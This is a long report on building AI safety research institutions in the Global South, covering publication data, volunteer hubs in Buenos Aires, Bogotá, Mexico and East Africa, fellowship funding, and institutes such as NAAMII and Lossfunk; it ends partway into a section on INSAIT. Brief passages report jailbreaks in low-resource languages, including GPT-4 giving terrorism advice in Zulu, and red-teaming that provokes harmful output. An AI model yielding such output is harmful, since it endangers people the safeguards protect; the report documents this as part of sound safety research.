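# Building institutions for AI safety research in countries without an established research ecosystem

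## What a country without a research ecosystem lacks

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over advanced ones. Some researchers test whether a chatbot will help a user plan an attack, or trace how a neural network arrives at its answers. Others advise governments on what to require of AI companies. In most countries nobody holds a permanent job doing any of this. Over the past few years, founders in Africa, Latin America and Asia have tried to create such jobs locally through student groups, non-profit institutes, companies and university centres.

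Countries without an established research ecosystem lack enough of the universities, funders, employers, senior researchers and equipment that let research careers continue in one place. Where an ecosystem exists, a student can take a course, find a supervisor, move into a salaried post and some years later hire students, all in the same city. Institution building means creating an organisation that keeps its staff, money and research programme after its founders leave. This is more demanding than field-building, which uses courses, fellowships and events to bring people into a field, because a course can succeed even if it doesn't run again the next year.

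An anchor institution is a permanent employer of senior researchers around which smaller groups can form. The AI company DeepMind started in London in 2010, and numerous start-ups and research organisations have since grown up around it, according to Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival*, a Romanian news report on the city's AI safety cluster. Frontier research adds to the leading edge of a field. "Frontier" also describes the most capable AI models, which few companies can afford to train, but a team can do frontier research without training one, for example by creating a new test that exposes a weakness in existing models.

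Researchers disagree about how much "AI safety" covers. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) notes that no universal definition exists and defines it broadly as the prevention and mitigation of harm from AI systems, with human rights at its core. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for an international group of governments, covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition covered. The choice of definition changes who counts as a safety researcher, so it affects every figure below.

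### Where the researchers and papers are

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles in a very large collection of academic literature. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, 21% of the articles have at least one author from an American organisation and 12% have at least one from a Chinese organisation. Among highly cited articles, the American share rises to 30% and the Chinese share to 16%, while the Indian share falls from 4% to 2%.

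The last column of the table comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts papers on "responsible AI" at six leading conferences. That category includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety.

| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all such articles | Share of highly cited ones | Responsible-AI papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 394 |
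| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 812 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 103 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | outside top ten |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% | 54 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 4% | 84 |
| Singapore | outside top ten | outside top ten | 3% | 112 |

No African or Latin American country reaches the top ten on any of these measures, but the numbers are rough. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses an earlier release of the same data, notes that the definition is deliberately broad, the classifier sometimes includes irrelevant articles, and only English titles and abstracts are covered. An article published solely in Spanish or Portuguese would not appear. In the conference counts, the United States led China by 788 papers to 322 in 2024, but a year later the American count had fallen by exactly half while the total for all countries rose 19%.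 Stanford HAI treats the reversal as consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally, though a change that large may also be partly due to how papers were counted.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed AI safety organisations and estimated the staff of each. The totals were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with 400 altogether in 2022. Of the more than one hundred entries, a handful are Chinese and none is an African, Latin American or South Asian group. Commenters objected that McAleese had missed many academics and Chinese institutes. The lists also omit the ILINA Program, which Wiaterek and colleagues name among Africa's existing hubs, so the absence of groups from these regions partly reflects which organisations are visible from outside.

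### Two starting points

A country can be missing from those lists for two different reasons. In some countries, almost nobody was doing top-tier computing research of any kind when the first founders arrived. Nepal was in this position before researchers set up the non-profit institute NAAMII. A founder in such a country has to supply nearly everything: supervisors who have published internationally, salaried research posts, computers, a funder willing to pay for rent and administration, and an organisation that can legally employ people and sign for grants. Machine learning research has to be established before, or alongside, the safety work that depends on it.

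Brazil, Argentina, India and South Africa have strong universities, machine-learning professors and plenty of able students, but few or no permanent groups working on safety. India is the clearest case. India and the United States together dominate the world in number of AI workers, according to interface's *Talent in talent out*, which draws on a September 2025 dataset covering 616 million workers. India's output of safety articles grew roughly sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024 on ETO's figures, though those articles averaged 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American ones.

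Countries without an established research ecosystem lack senior researchers who specialize in AI safety, paid positions for safety work, and core funding, which covers salaries, rent and administration and isn't tied to a single project. Latin America's national science councils, for instance, fund AI research broadly but have no identifiable budget line for safety. A university can act as a legal host and provide some computing power if one of its departments is interested in the topic.

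China shows how much one missing part of a research ecosystem can matter. It ranks first or second in every column of the table, yet ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that graduates there who want to work on AI risk full-time find an underfunded PhD track or a handful of positions. Private wealth is abundant, but independent safety work has almost no money because the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and China has no counterpart to Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the American philanthropic funder that is a main source of AI safety grants.

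Each gap tends to produce the next. The best evidence on how this happens concerns supervision and comes from the rich hubs. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Interviewees said senior researchers were so scarce that organisations with money to hire could not take on more juniors. These organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision, and relied most on having worked with the candidate or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew. These are impressions from interviews, and a fellowship provider has an interest in finding that fellowships matter, but the mechanism is plausible and has a greater effect far from the hubs. A graduate in Kathmandu or Córdoba with no senior safety researcher nearby has nobody to write a reference. Without one, the graduate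 gets no safety post and changes field or leaves, so ten years later the country still has no senior safety researcher.

A lack of funding can also perpetuate itself. A group with no legal status struggles to accept a grant, so it pays no salaries. Its members do research at weekends, and their thin record makes the next funder cautious. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the opposite cycle at leading companies, which attract talent that helps them secure funding, and this strengthens their position. It also cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad.

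Computing power and access to models are concentrated where the money is. Five cloud companies based in the United States control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Stanford HAI found that companies, rather than universities, produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that they no longer disclose the training code or size of several of the largest. Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. A volunteer group in Lagos has the same access as any customer, plus the open-weight models that anyone can download. That is enough for a good deal of frontier research, including most tests of how a model behaves in a neglected language, but not for examining a model its developer has not released.

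### Three strategies in Latin America

Latin Americans who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have followed three strategies. One is to join laboratories, fellowships and think tanks in the Global North and contribute from there. Researchers born in Brazil, Argentina and Peru now work at British and American policy institutes. Founders disagree about whether a country gains or loses when these researchers leave.

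Another strategy is for the region to build its own models, computing power and institutions, on the theory that people cannot shape technology they do not own. The most prominent attempt is LatamGPT, an open language model coordinated by the Chilean AI centre CENIA and trained on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. It aims for sovereignty and representation. As of June 2026, no systematic safety evaluation of it was known, so owning a model has not so far led to safety research.

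The remaining strategy is to reshape foreign methods for local use. Brazilians call this *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, a term the modernist writers of the 1920s used for devouring a foreign influence and making something of one's own from it. MiJaBench, from a group at the Federal University of Goiás, adapts adversarial red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, into a bilingual English–Portuguese test with prompts aimed at different minority groups. It found that a model's willingness to refuse a harmful request can vary sharply depending on which group the request targets. This finding is useful to anyone who deploys the same models elsewhere, and it took a team with native Portuguese to look for it.

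By mid-2026 Latin America was training people in AI safety but had almost no permanent institutions for them to join. The strongest training effort is in Buenos Aires, where the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members. It runs courses, weekly workshops where participants re-implement recent papers in code, and a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Its members publish on central technical topics, such as whether a model's written reasoning can reveal what it is about to do. But much of that work comes out of hackathons and workshops, without the computing power, funding or continuity of a laboratory, and it seldom develops into a research programme. Two of the region's best-known training programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have already closed. The oldest of these efforts began only in 2022, so the region has had little time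 to develop senior people.

No Latin American university appeared to have a group devoted to technical alignment with its own faculty posts and computing power. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Accounts conflict on whether Brazil has a national AI safety institute. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* lists Brazil among the countries that have established one, but the most developed Brazilian plan was still a proposal in mid-2026, with no mandate or budget.

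### Why build at home, and the case against

Founders and their allies give three reasons for building institutions outside London and San Francisco, where the jobs are, and they usually start with exposure to risk. Wiaterek and colleagues expect advanced AI to do disproportionate damage in Africa and point to AI avatars that spread disinformation in Burkina Faso. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably fewer than 10% of people yet use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use weakens the argument for harms that come from using the tools, but has little bearing on forged videos or automated fraud, which can harm people who have never used a chatbot.

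Founders also want a voice in AI governance. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. A government without its own experts can attend international negotiations but will struggle to challenge claims made there.

Of the reasons for doing safety research locally, language has the strongest technical basis. Users can bypass a model's safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Anyone with a translation tool can exploit such a weakness, so finding it protects people well beyond South Africa. Speakers of the language are the obvious people to look for it, but a laboratory in London could hire them too, so language alone does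 not settle where they should be employed.

The main objection to building AI safety research institutions comes from critics who, like the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, hold that work on catastrophic risk draws attention, money and legitimacy away from the harm AI systems already do to marginalised people. The newest statement of this objection, *Whose Safety?* by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), comes partly from Brazil. It uses language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. About 78% of the ethics papers discuss direct harm to society, but just 11% of the safety papers do. Race comes up in eight of the 2,182 safety papers, and none of them names Black or African-diaspora communities.

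Part of the contrast follows from the method, which put each paper in exactly one class and defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups. A paper about discrimination would therefore normally be classed as ethics. Silva acknowledges that the definitions are the main design decision and argues that they mirror the ones companies and governments use. Faster growth in one field also doesn't prove that it displaced another. At the six conferences Stanford HAI tracks, papers on fairness and bias rose 13% in 2025, while those on security and safety rose 23%. Paper counts are weak evidence, however, of whether one field takes grants or ministers' time from another. Displacement would hurt most there, and a new institute in a poor country competes for both.

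Returning to present harms would not by itself move research to the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of who publishes on AI bias, found that the United States accounts for 48.7% of first-authored papers and that Africa, South Asia and Latin America remain substantially underrepresented. Some Latin American researchers decline to choose between the two agendas. They point to gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI rather than a sudden takeover. This resembles an old worry in countries such as Brazil and Argentina about depending on technology that foreigners own and control.

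## Volunteer groups and how they become organisations

An AI safety group in a country without an established research ecosystem usually starts with a few volunteers who also work or study. Groups that grow tend to begin with a reading group, then add a course, a weekend research event, a paid fellowship and finally a salaried post. Some skip steps, and few have created a salaried post.

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) has been through the whole sequence. It started in 2024, and in a 2026 funding appeal it describes itself as the largest AI safety hub in Latin America, run by 16 volunteers and with over 250 people in its WhatsApp community. Most of the figures below come from such appeals or from organisers' own write-ups, whose writers had reason to present the work favourably.

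### Reading groups and courses

A reading group needs a room, a chat channel and one person who has read the paper. BAISH's group in Buenos Aires meets every other Thursday, according to *Our Programs*. A member presents a paper for 30 to 40 minutes, the others discuss it for about as long, and the group posts the recording on YouTube. After a few months the organisers know who attends regularly and who can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion. But newcomers struggle to follow research papers, so the group stays small until somebody agrees to teach them.

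Teaching takes far more time. The BAISH introductory course lasts 13 weeks, with two and a half hours in person every Friday and another two or three hours of reading. To earn a certificate, participants must attend seven of nine sessions and finish a small project. They also need good English, because most of the literature is in English.

Local groups no longer have to write their own curriculum. BAISH has run eight cohorts of courses from BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, with three small grants from BlueDot. These cohorts, four earlier courses and a research workshop have together reached over 80 people. AI Safety Collab, a programme for local groups, supplies a syllabus, templates, facilitator training and help with marketing, and reports that 63% of participants in earlier rounds completed the course. A group still has to find facilitators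 who know the subject well enough to correct mistakes and will come back every week.

AI Safety East Africa ran into this limit in 2025, its first year. It received over 150 applications from across the region and accepted 40 learners, whom it taught in four cohorts. Of these, 22 earned a certificate in technical safety or governance. This 55% completion rate is lower than AI Safety Collab's, but the gap amounts to about three of the 40 learners. The organisers say they turned applicants away because they had too few volunteers and facilitators. They had no outside funding, and the co-founders paid the costs themselves.

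Several learners started promising projects that the group lacked the capacity to supervise. In early 2026 Mercy Kyalo's appeal on the funding website Manifund, *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, asked for at least $500 to maintain communication tools and administration. The full $5,000 would also pay for small research grants, workshops and the completion of the stalled projects. With 29 days left, the appeal had raised nothing. The founders warned that the group might become inactive. This is a common outcome for volunteer programmes, and Condor Camp in Brazil also closed.

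BAISH had more help at the same stage. Before 2026, when it stopped relying on small grants, it received $15,000 from BlueDot, $12,500 from a Coefficient Giving fund for university organisers and $6,000 from Kairos, an American organisation that supports student groups.

### A weekend of research

People who finish a course know some of the literature but have usually produced no work that a mentor or employer can judge. A research hackathon gives them a weekend to produce such work. Apart Research organises these events worldwide. By November 2025 it had counted over 5,000 participants and 485 research reports across 45 hackathons. It uses the hackathons as a first filter, and the best teams can continue into a development programme called Studio and then a fellowship.

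Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon, held on 19–21 June 2026, drew 216 submissions. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance. The event had 17 physical hubs across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and volunteers ran at least the Colombian and Mexican ones. Teams in New Delhi submitted 21 projects, those in Cape Town and Bengaluru 14 each, and those in Dodoma one. About 60% of all submissions came from the hub cities, based on the locations teams gave.

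*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) is the fullest account of a hub. Gelves is a political scientist with a full-time job who had never attended a hackathon and began organising this one six weeks before it took place. The hub had roughly 40 places and 179 applicants. Gelves accepted about 60, expecting many to drop out, and 33 arrived on the Friday. Although Sunday was a national election day, 24 people were still working that day, and 25 of the original 33 eventually submitted a report.

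Two of the Bogotá hub's 11 projects won prizes and two more received honourable mentions. One winning team built an open dataset of attacks by illegal armed groups in Colombia using modified commercial drones, a subject on which local knowledge helps. The prizes slightly overstate the hub's performance, because the organisers reserved three of the six for Latin America. The ranking against all 216 reports is a better measure, and six of the hub's 11 placed in the top fifth.

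In Mexico, a volunteer team ran two hackathon hubs at once, in Mérida and Guadalajara. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026) gives one budget for both, so the cost of each hub is unknown.

| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Attended | 33 | 65 (44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara, 3 online) |
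| Reports submitted | 11 | 19 |
| Reports in the top fifth of all entries | 6 | 1 |
| Cash spent | about $3,430 | about $2,275 (38,728 pesos) |
| Cash per participant | $104 | $35 |
| Cash per report | about $310 | about $120 |
| Preparation | six weeks, mostly one person | three months, six organisers |

Food was the largest expense in Bogotá, at $1,594 for seven meals and snacks. Gelves also paid $528 for a large rented house, where participants from other cities slept, and $306 towards their travel. The Mexican team got its venues free from universities and a state government, and spent mainly on food and logistics. Apart covered the prizes, judging and online platform centrally and gave the Bogotá hub about $3,030 of its budget. The figures therefore cover only the cost of adding a hub to an existing hackathon, and exclude the computing bills and mobile data that Bogotá participants paid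 for themselves.

Mexico spent about a third as much per participant as Bogotá, but its whole budget produced only one report in the top fifth, while Bogotá spent about $570 for each of its reports in that group. The samples are small, and the two teams had different aims. Gelves asked every applicant what problem they would work on and how they would start, and favoured people who had already engaged with AI safety. AI Safety México aimed at beginners. Most of its participants were students or early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before.

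Many people in Mexico came to the event expecting to build a product. A three-hour rehearsal on the first day revealed this early enough for mentors to steer them towards a research question. AI Safety México and colleagues also credit talks held in the months before the event with improving the proposals, and they found that working mainly in Spanish removed a barrier. They would hold the event in two cities again, despite the extra planning.

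Gelves recommends renting a house, accepting about 50% more people than there are places, and recruiting well-known judges before advertising. LinkedIn advertisements costing about $180 brought in one application, while messages to professors and local technology groups brought in nearly everyone else. The worst mistakes were easy to fix. For example, nobody published a list of participants and their ideas, so people struggled to form teams on the Friday, and one strong participant left partly for that reason.

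In Mexico, mentors who stayed involved all weekend helped keep teams from settling for a demonstration. Bogotá had governance mentors on site, but its best technical mentors were online, and the technical teams said they needed more in-person help.

After the weekend, somebody has to keep the teams working. In Bogotá, 14 of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey said they were trying to move into AI safety, and nine were continuing their project or starting related work. Gelves advises treating the first figure with caution, and about half the participants didn't answer the survey. Since then, the volunteers have arranged a picnic and individual conversations, and have kept sharing job and course notices. One Mexican project on AI regulation won a place in Apart's fellowship. The organisers of an earlier event in Chile admit in the *Chilean AIS hackathon retrospective* that they should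 have followed up sooner on participants' interest.

### Paid fellowships

A fellowship is a paid research placement of fixed length, usually with an outside mentor. The pay lets students who would otherwise need a part-time job spend those hours on research. Local groups also call unpaid courses fellowships. AI Safety Nepal, for example, plans a five-week fellowship of discussion groups and a short project at a cost of $5,527. It wants another $5,500 to mentor the best three to five projects for three months. Over 70 people applied for its opening event within a week, but in November 2026 the group still needed to raise $8,118.

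In Buenos Aires, members of the BAISH community started a research fellowship called AISAR. Scholars receive $600 a month and a computing budget to work 20 hours a week for six months on topics such as interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The first round, in the second half of 2025, had six scholars. BAISH says the next will have 15.

A single grant of $77,000, awarded on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, funded a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires (Good Ventures, *AI Safety Argentina*, 2025). Stipends come to $21,600 for six scholars and would come to $54,000 for 15. The programme also needed established researchers at the university who were willing to supervise, and two people, Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé, to lead it. East Africa's stalled projects lacked both money and supervisors.

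A scholar leaves with half a year of research and a mentor who can write a reference, both of which an isolated graduate lacks. The next difficulty is finding an employer. BAISH says it was instrumental in placing five members, including directors, in full-time AI safety roles at organisations such as Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research. It also counts 20 members placed in outside fellowships and training programmes, with eight places at ML4Good, a training camp, and four each at the research programmes MARS and SPAR. The full list adds up to 25 places, so some people probably took more than one.

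"Instrumental" is BAISH's own judgement, and able students in Buenos Aires might have found some of these places anyway. The three employers it names are all foreign. A job with one of them is a success for the member and perhaps for the field, but the local group can lose one of its most experienced volunteers. BAISH accepts this and aims to prepare people for useful work in Argentina or abroad. It also has local sister projects, including a research organisation at the university called FAIR and the regional network LANAIS.

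### The first salary

By 2026 the volunteers at BAISH were also running monthly social events for 50 to 80 people, though each could give only limited hours. A funder was paying students to do research, but the volunteers' own grants covered day-to-day expenses and the contracts barred spending on salaries. The directors therefore donated their own money to hire the first staff, a part-time operations lead and some community managers.

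BAISH then asked for salaries directly, at $3,000 a month for each full-time post:

| Request | Posts | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | 1.5 | 6 months | A full-time community lead to find talent, run events and build links with other organisations, plus a part-time operations lead |
| $45,000 | 2.5 | 6 months | The same, plus a full-time lead for a planned governance think tank that would advise local politicians |

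The project received the smaller sum. Manifund shows a $27,000 payment at the end of July 2026 from grantmaking.ai, a new $1 million funding round for work on existential risk from AI. The round offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project and did not require applicants to have a legal entity. When a funder does require one, volunteers may need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for them.

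Six months of pay provides little security. If both posts began in August, the money will run out around the end of January 2027, and the community lead will have to spend part of those six months looking for the next grant. Groups in richer countries face the same problem. In early 2026, AI Safety Hungary advertised for an operations lead with a two-month trial followed by a contract of about five months, renewable only if the person did well and funding was still available.

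Small grants that pay for people's time are becoming easier to find. BlueDot Impact's earlier rules, in *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, set most grants between £50 and £1,000 and typically did not pay people for their own time. BlueDot later raised the maximum to $10,000, and its *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* extended the scheme to events and community building. By late 2026, its *Rapid Grants* offered up to $20,000 and covered time and living costs. Its *Career Transition Grants* offer up to $200,000 to people moving into the field full-time, but they support an individual's career, so an organiser would have to justify the funding on that basis.

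Some groups cannot receive this money because BlueDot cannot send payments to India or Sudan. The New Delhi and Bengaluru hubs produced 35 hackathon projects between them, and AI Safety East Africa has found learners and facilitators in Sudan.

### Whether organiser time is the limit

Gelves concludes that the Bogotá hub was short of organiser time, not talent or money. The organisers had to fit all the outreach, mentoring and follow-up into nights and weekends. Plenty of people applied, newcomers produced work that the judges recognised, and the cost per participant was low.

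The claim about talent holds for beginners. Bogotá had over four applicants for every place and AI Safety East Africa had nearly four, so neither group was short of people to teach. But applying takes little effort, and a good weekend report doesn't show that the people who wrote it could sustain a research programme.

Experienced people are harder to find, according to the same account by Gelves. Colombia's best technical safety researchers are few and mostly live abroad, so the technical teams had too little in-person help. AI Safety Colombia has also not found the experienced co-director it needs. In Buenos Aires, BAISH says it is held back by a lack of time and seniority. It thinks the most likely reason its project would fail is not finding the right person to hire, and it had one candidate in mind.

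The claim about money depends on counting the organiser's labour as free. If Gelves worked half-time for the six weeks, that labour would add about $2,100 at the BAISH rate of $3,000 a month, raising the cost per participant from $104 to roughly $167. If each of the six Mexican organisers gave one day a week for three months, their time would be worth about $10,800 at the same rate, and the cost per participant would rise from $35 to about $200. These figures are only illustrations, because neither team published its hours and local wages differ. Still, even under very modest assumptions, unpaid labour would be the largest cost of the Mexican event.

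A salary would buy that labour, and Gelves asks for one in the same write-up. These groups are therefore limited by money, specifically money to pay someone for long enough to leave another job. Six months of one organiser at the BAISH rate costs $18,000, more than five Bogotá weekends. A funder can pay for every meal and venue a group asks for and still leave it short of time. AI Safety East Africa's appeal included no salary, and the full $5,000 it wanted would have covered less than two months at the BAISH rate.

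AI tools can help an organiser do more in the same time. Gelves spent about $330 on them, and AI agents built the website, drafted messages to technology groups and sent personalised emails to around 50 professors. Without them, one person with a job could hardly have prepared the event in six weeks. The tools were less useful during the event itself. On the opening evening, a volunteer gave an AI-written talk on governance that failed to engage the audience, and Gelves had to take over.

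AI safety as a whole has plenty of money for organisers. Kairos, which gave BAISH one of its early grants, announced in 2026 that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It argues that the field now lacks generalists, the people who run programmes and organisations, more than it lacks researchers. Kairos trains generalists, so it has an interest in saying this, but its view matches what the volunteers in Bogotá and Buenos Aires describe. Its senior posts start at $140,000 a year, nearly four times the annual rate BAISH proposed for a senior organiser. Kairos also plans to fund regional organisers who each serve many groups, though it has not said how many will work outside the United States and Europe.

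The BAISH grant is a chance to check whether paid time makes the difference. Manifund says grantees in that round must post public updates every quarter, so outsiders can see whether the group runs more courses and supports more research once it has staff. The growth from six scholars to 15 shouldn't count, since BAISH had already announced it when it asked for the salaries. If new staff recruit more beginners but still can't find anyone to supervise them, the shortage of senior researchers was limiting the group more than the lack of paid time.

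A group can also draw on people another organisation already pays. Two of the five people leading AI Safety Nepal hold positions at NAAMII, the research institute in Kathmandu.

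## Non-profit research institutes started from nothing

AI Safety Nepal can draw on the staff of NAAMII (the Nepal Applied Mathematics and Informatics Institute for Research), a general AI institute that Nepali researchers had already spent several years building in Kathmandu. NAAMII dates from 2018 and funds itself project by project. Lossfunk, a laboratory in Bangalore, runs on one entrepreneur's money. INSAIT, in Sofia, Bulgaria, has a ten-year funding commitment from the state and two Swiss universities as partners. None of the three began as an AI safety organisation, and Bulgaria's membership of the European Union opens funding that Nepal and India can't easily reach. They are still useful to compare because anyone starting a safety institute faces some of the same questions, and their founders answered them very differently.

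| | NAAMII | Lossfunk | INSAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Company that distributes no profit | Private lab with no commercial aims | Special unit of Sofia University |
| Who decides the research | Leaders of autonomous groups | Researchers, with the founder steering attention and computing power | Professors, under a supervisory board |
| Who pays | Project funders and industry partners | The founder | The state, EU programmes and companies |
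| Who works there | Local research staff, with many group leaders employed abroad | Fellows and interns on stipends | Salaried professors, postdocs and doctoral students |
| If the founder leaves | Groups could continue, but little holds them together | The money probably stops | The university and the state commitment remain |

### NAAMII: research before core funding

Bishesh Khanal, NAAMII's founding director, earned a doctorate in France and worked on automated ultrasound in London before moving back to Nepal in January 2019. He and his co-founders believed that trying to change Nepal's universities would achieve nothing, according to Nepali Times, so they started a small centre outside them. They set it up as a company that distributes no profit.

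NAAMII's founders chose to start without core funding. *Equitable Global AI Innovation Ecosystem and Open Science* (Khanal, 2025) calls this the low-resource first phase. Every salary had to come from a project or another employer, and Khanal himself was also a senior AI scientist at the company Fusemachines in 2019. The founders could begin without persuading a donor to back an institute with no track record, and no single donor could close it by withdrawing. But this approach leaves administration to people who would rather do research, and a good researcher may have no job when a project ends. By October 2025, seven years after the founding, Khanal was looking for core funding for infrastructure and operations.

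NAAMII's research groups are autonomous. Many of the leaders are adjuncts who run their groups from abroad while keeping jobs at universities such as ETH Zurich, Oxford, Yale and KAIST in South Korea. In those groups, the foreign university pays the most expensive member, and NAAMII has to fund only the people in Kathmandu. The founders promised in NAAMII's *Mission Statement* that every project would have at least one principal investigator based in Nepal and would recruit trainees from local universities.

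Khanal's quick search found almost no papers from Nepal at top-tier computing venues before 2019, and he counts more than 60 since then. *Health AI in Nepal* (Khanal, 2026) reports that NAAMII has produced over 75 research articles since its founding. By April 2026, the institute had trained over 80 research staff, and its researchers had supervised five master's theses and three doctorates. The doctorates were from universities in the United States, Spain and Germany.

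These figures come from the founder and are rough. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the number of trained staff went from "over 60" to "over 80" while the number of articles stayed at "over 75". Paper counts also overstate local research at an institute with remote leaders, since a professor in Zurich who adds a NAAMII affiliation raises Nepal's total even if most of the work happened in Zurich. The number of trained staff is better evidence of new capacity in Kathmandu, although it doesn't show how many still work in Nepal.

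Much of NAAMII's research is in health, where its questions come from local shortages. One project, with money from the Gates Foundation, is about ultrasound in rural clinics that have no specialist. A health worker moves the probe over the abdomen along fixed lines, and a model checks the image quality during the scan. The project's dataset has 2,000 videos of these scans from a city teaching hospital and a rural health centre. Another team trains models to find diarrhoea-causing parasites in food, water and stool samples, and has uploaded the nearly 195,000 smartphone microscope images it uses. Hospitals want cheaper tests like these, and global health funders already have budgets for them.

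The Annual Nepal AI School started in the same year as the institute. It had run only four times by October 2025, in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. Khanal reports over 1,500 applications, 550 participants from more than 30 countries, and 65 speakers. A school like this also gives a young institute with no reputation a cheap way to meet future trainees and foreign collaborators.

NAAMII does research and development for companies, incubates start-ups and trains senior officials, managers and school pupils. In a December 2019 talk, *Research Outside Universities in Nepal*, Khanal (2019) was already asking how a research organisation could sustain itself without becoming a consulting or training firm, or an NGO that writes reports. Such work is tempting because a client will pay for a two-day course now, while a conference paper may take a year and brings in no money directly. NAAMII's papers at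 selective conferences such as CVPR and NeurIPS suggest that it has avoided this so far, though the share of staff time spent on courses and contracts would be a better test.

If Khanal left, NAAMII would lose the principal investigator of its ultrasound work and its main public advocate. Other groups, such as Raunak Shrestha's genomics group, which studies drug-resistant tuberculosis, have their own leaders and could continue. The bigger weakness is that adjuncts with secure jobs elsewhere lose little if they drop their Nepali group, and NAAMII has no core funding to pay someone to keep the group going. NAAMII is therefore only partly an anchor institution, and its search for core funding matters more to its survival than publishing more papers.

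### Lossfunk: one founder's money

Paras Chopra founded the software company Wingify, which a private equity firm bought in a $200 million deal. Inc42's *Paras Chopra Plans Reasoning Model AI Lab After Leaving Wingfy* describes his original plan for a lab that would build efficient reasoning models and seek support from India's national AI programme. Lossfunk, the lab he started, has a different purpose. Its charter, last updated in November 2025, commits it to basic questions about intelligence and complex systems and rules out building foundation models or products. Chopra funds the lab himself.

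Lossfunk gives its researchers unusual freedom. Its list of research questions includes whether a mathematical multiverse exists, which a company or ministry would probably not fund. Researchers write their own plans and run their own projects, which usually take six to nine months from idea to paper. They post updates almost daily, and the lab treats a project as inactive after more than two weeks without one. Chopra and other researchers discuss selected projects every week, and the lab gives computing power to active projects that fit its focus. Chopra therefore influences which topics progress, even though he doesn't assign them.

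People typically stay at Lossfunk for 6 to 24 months and then leave for industry, graduate school or a start-up, which the charter treats as success. The lab offers a one-year fellowship for people shortly before or after a doctorate, a student internship of three to six months, and a six-week residency with about ten seats. It asks residents for at least 15 hours of project work a week. Full-time fellows and interns receive a stipend, which the lab reviews once a year and tries to raise in line with the cost of living. Chopra says Lossfunk won't compete with commercial labs on pay. The lab covers conference travel only for a paper in the main programme of a leading conference or in a top journal, which pushes short-term researchers towards work that a future employer will recognise.

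Chopra doesn't intend to raise venture capital, so there are no investors to demand a product and no share options for staff. The charter allows for the rare project with commercial value, but an outside investor must first commit early-stage money, as a check that somebody else believes in the idea. The researchers involved would then form a separate company and hold most of its shares, and Lossfunk would keep 5–10% as a licensing fee.

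Lossfunk was still active in August 2026, when its researchers held a public showcase in Bangalore, according to Startup Grants India. Its future depends on Chopra's fortune and continued interest, and he may change his mind. He closed his previous venture, a consumer AI start-up called Nintee, about a year after launching it and returned most of the money to its investors. An endowment or a second donor would reduce this risk. The short stays are a harder problem for building an institution, because a researcher who leaves after two years takes away the experience needed to supervise the next one.

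### INSAIT: a state institute with Swiss partners

INSAIT, the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology, also began with a scholar working abroad. Martin Vechev, a Bulgarian professor at ETH Zurich, wanted an institute in Sofia that could attract researchers from anywhere. Vechev told KInsights (2022) that it took about 18 months to win over ETH Zurich and its sister university EPFL in Lausanne, which had plenty of applicants and no particular interest in Bulgaria. His research group's standing helped persuade them.

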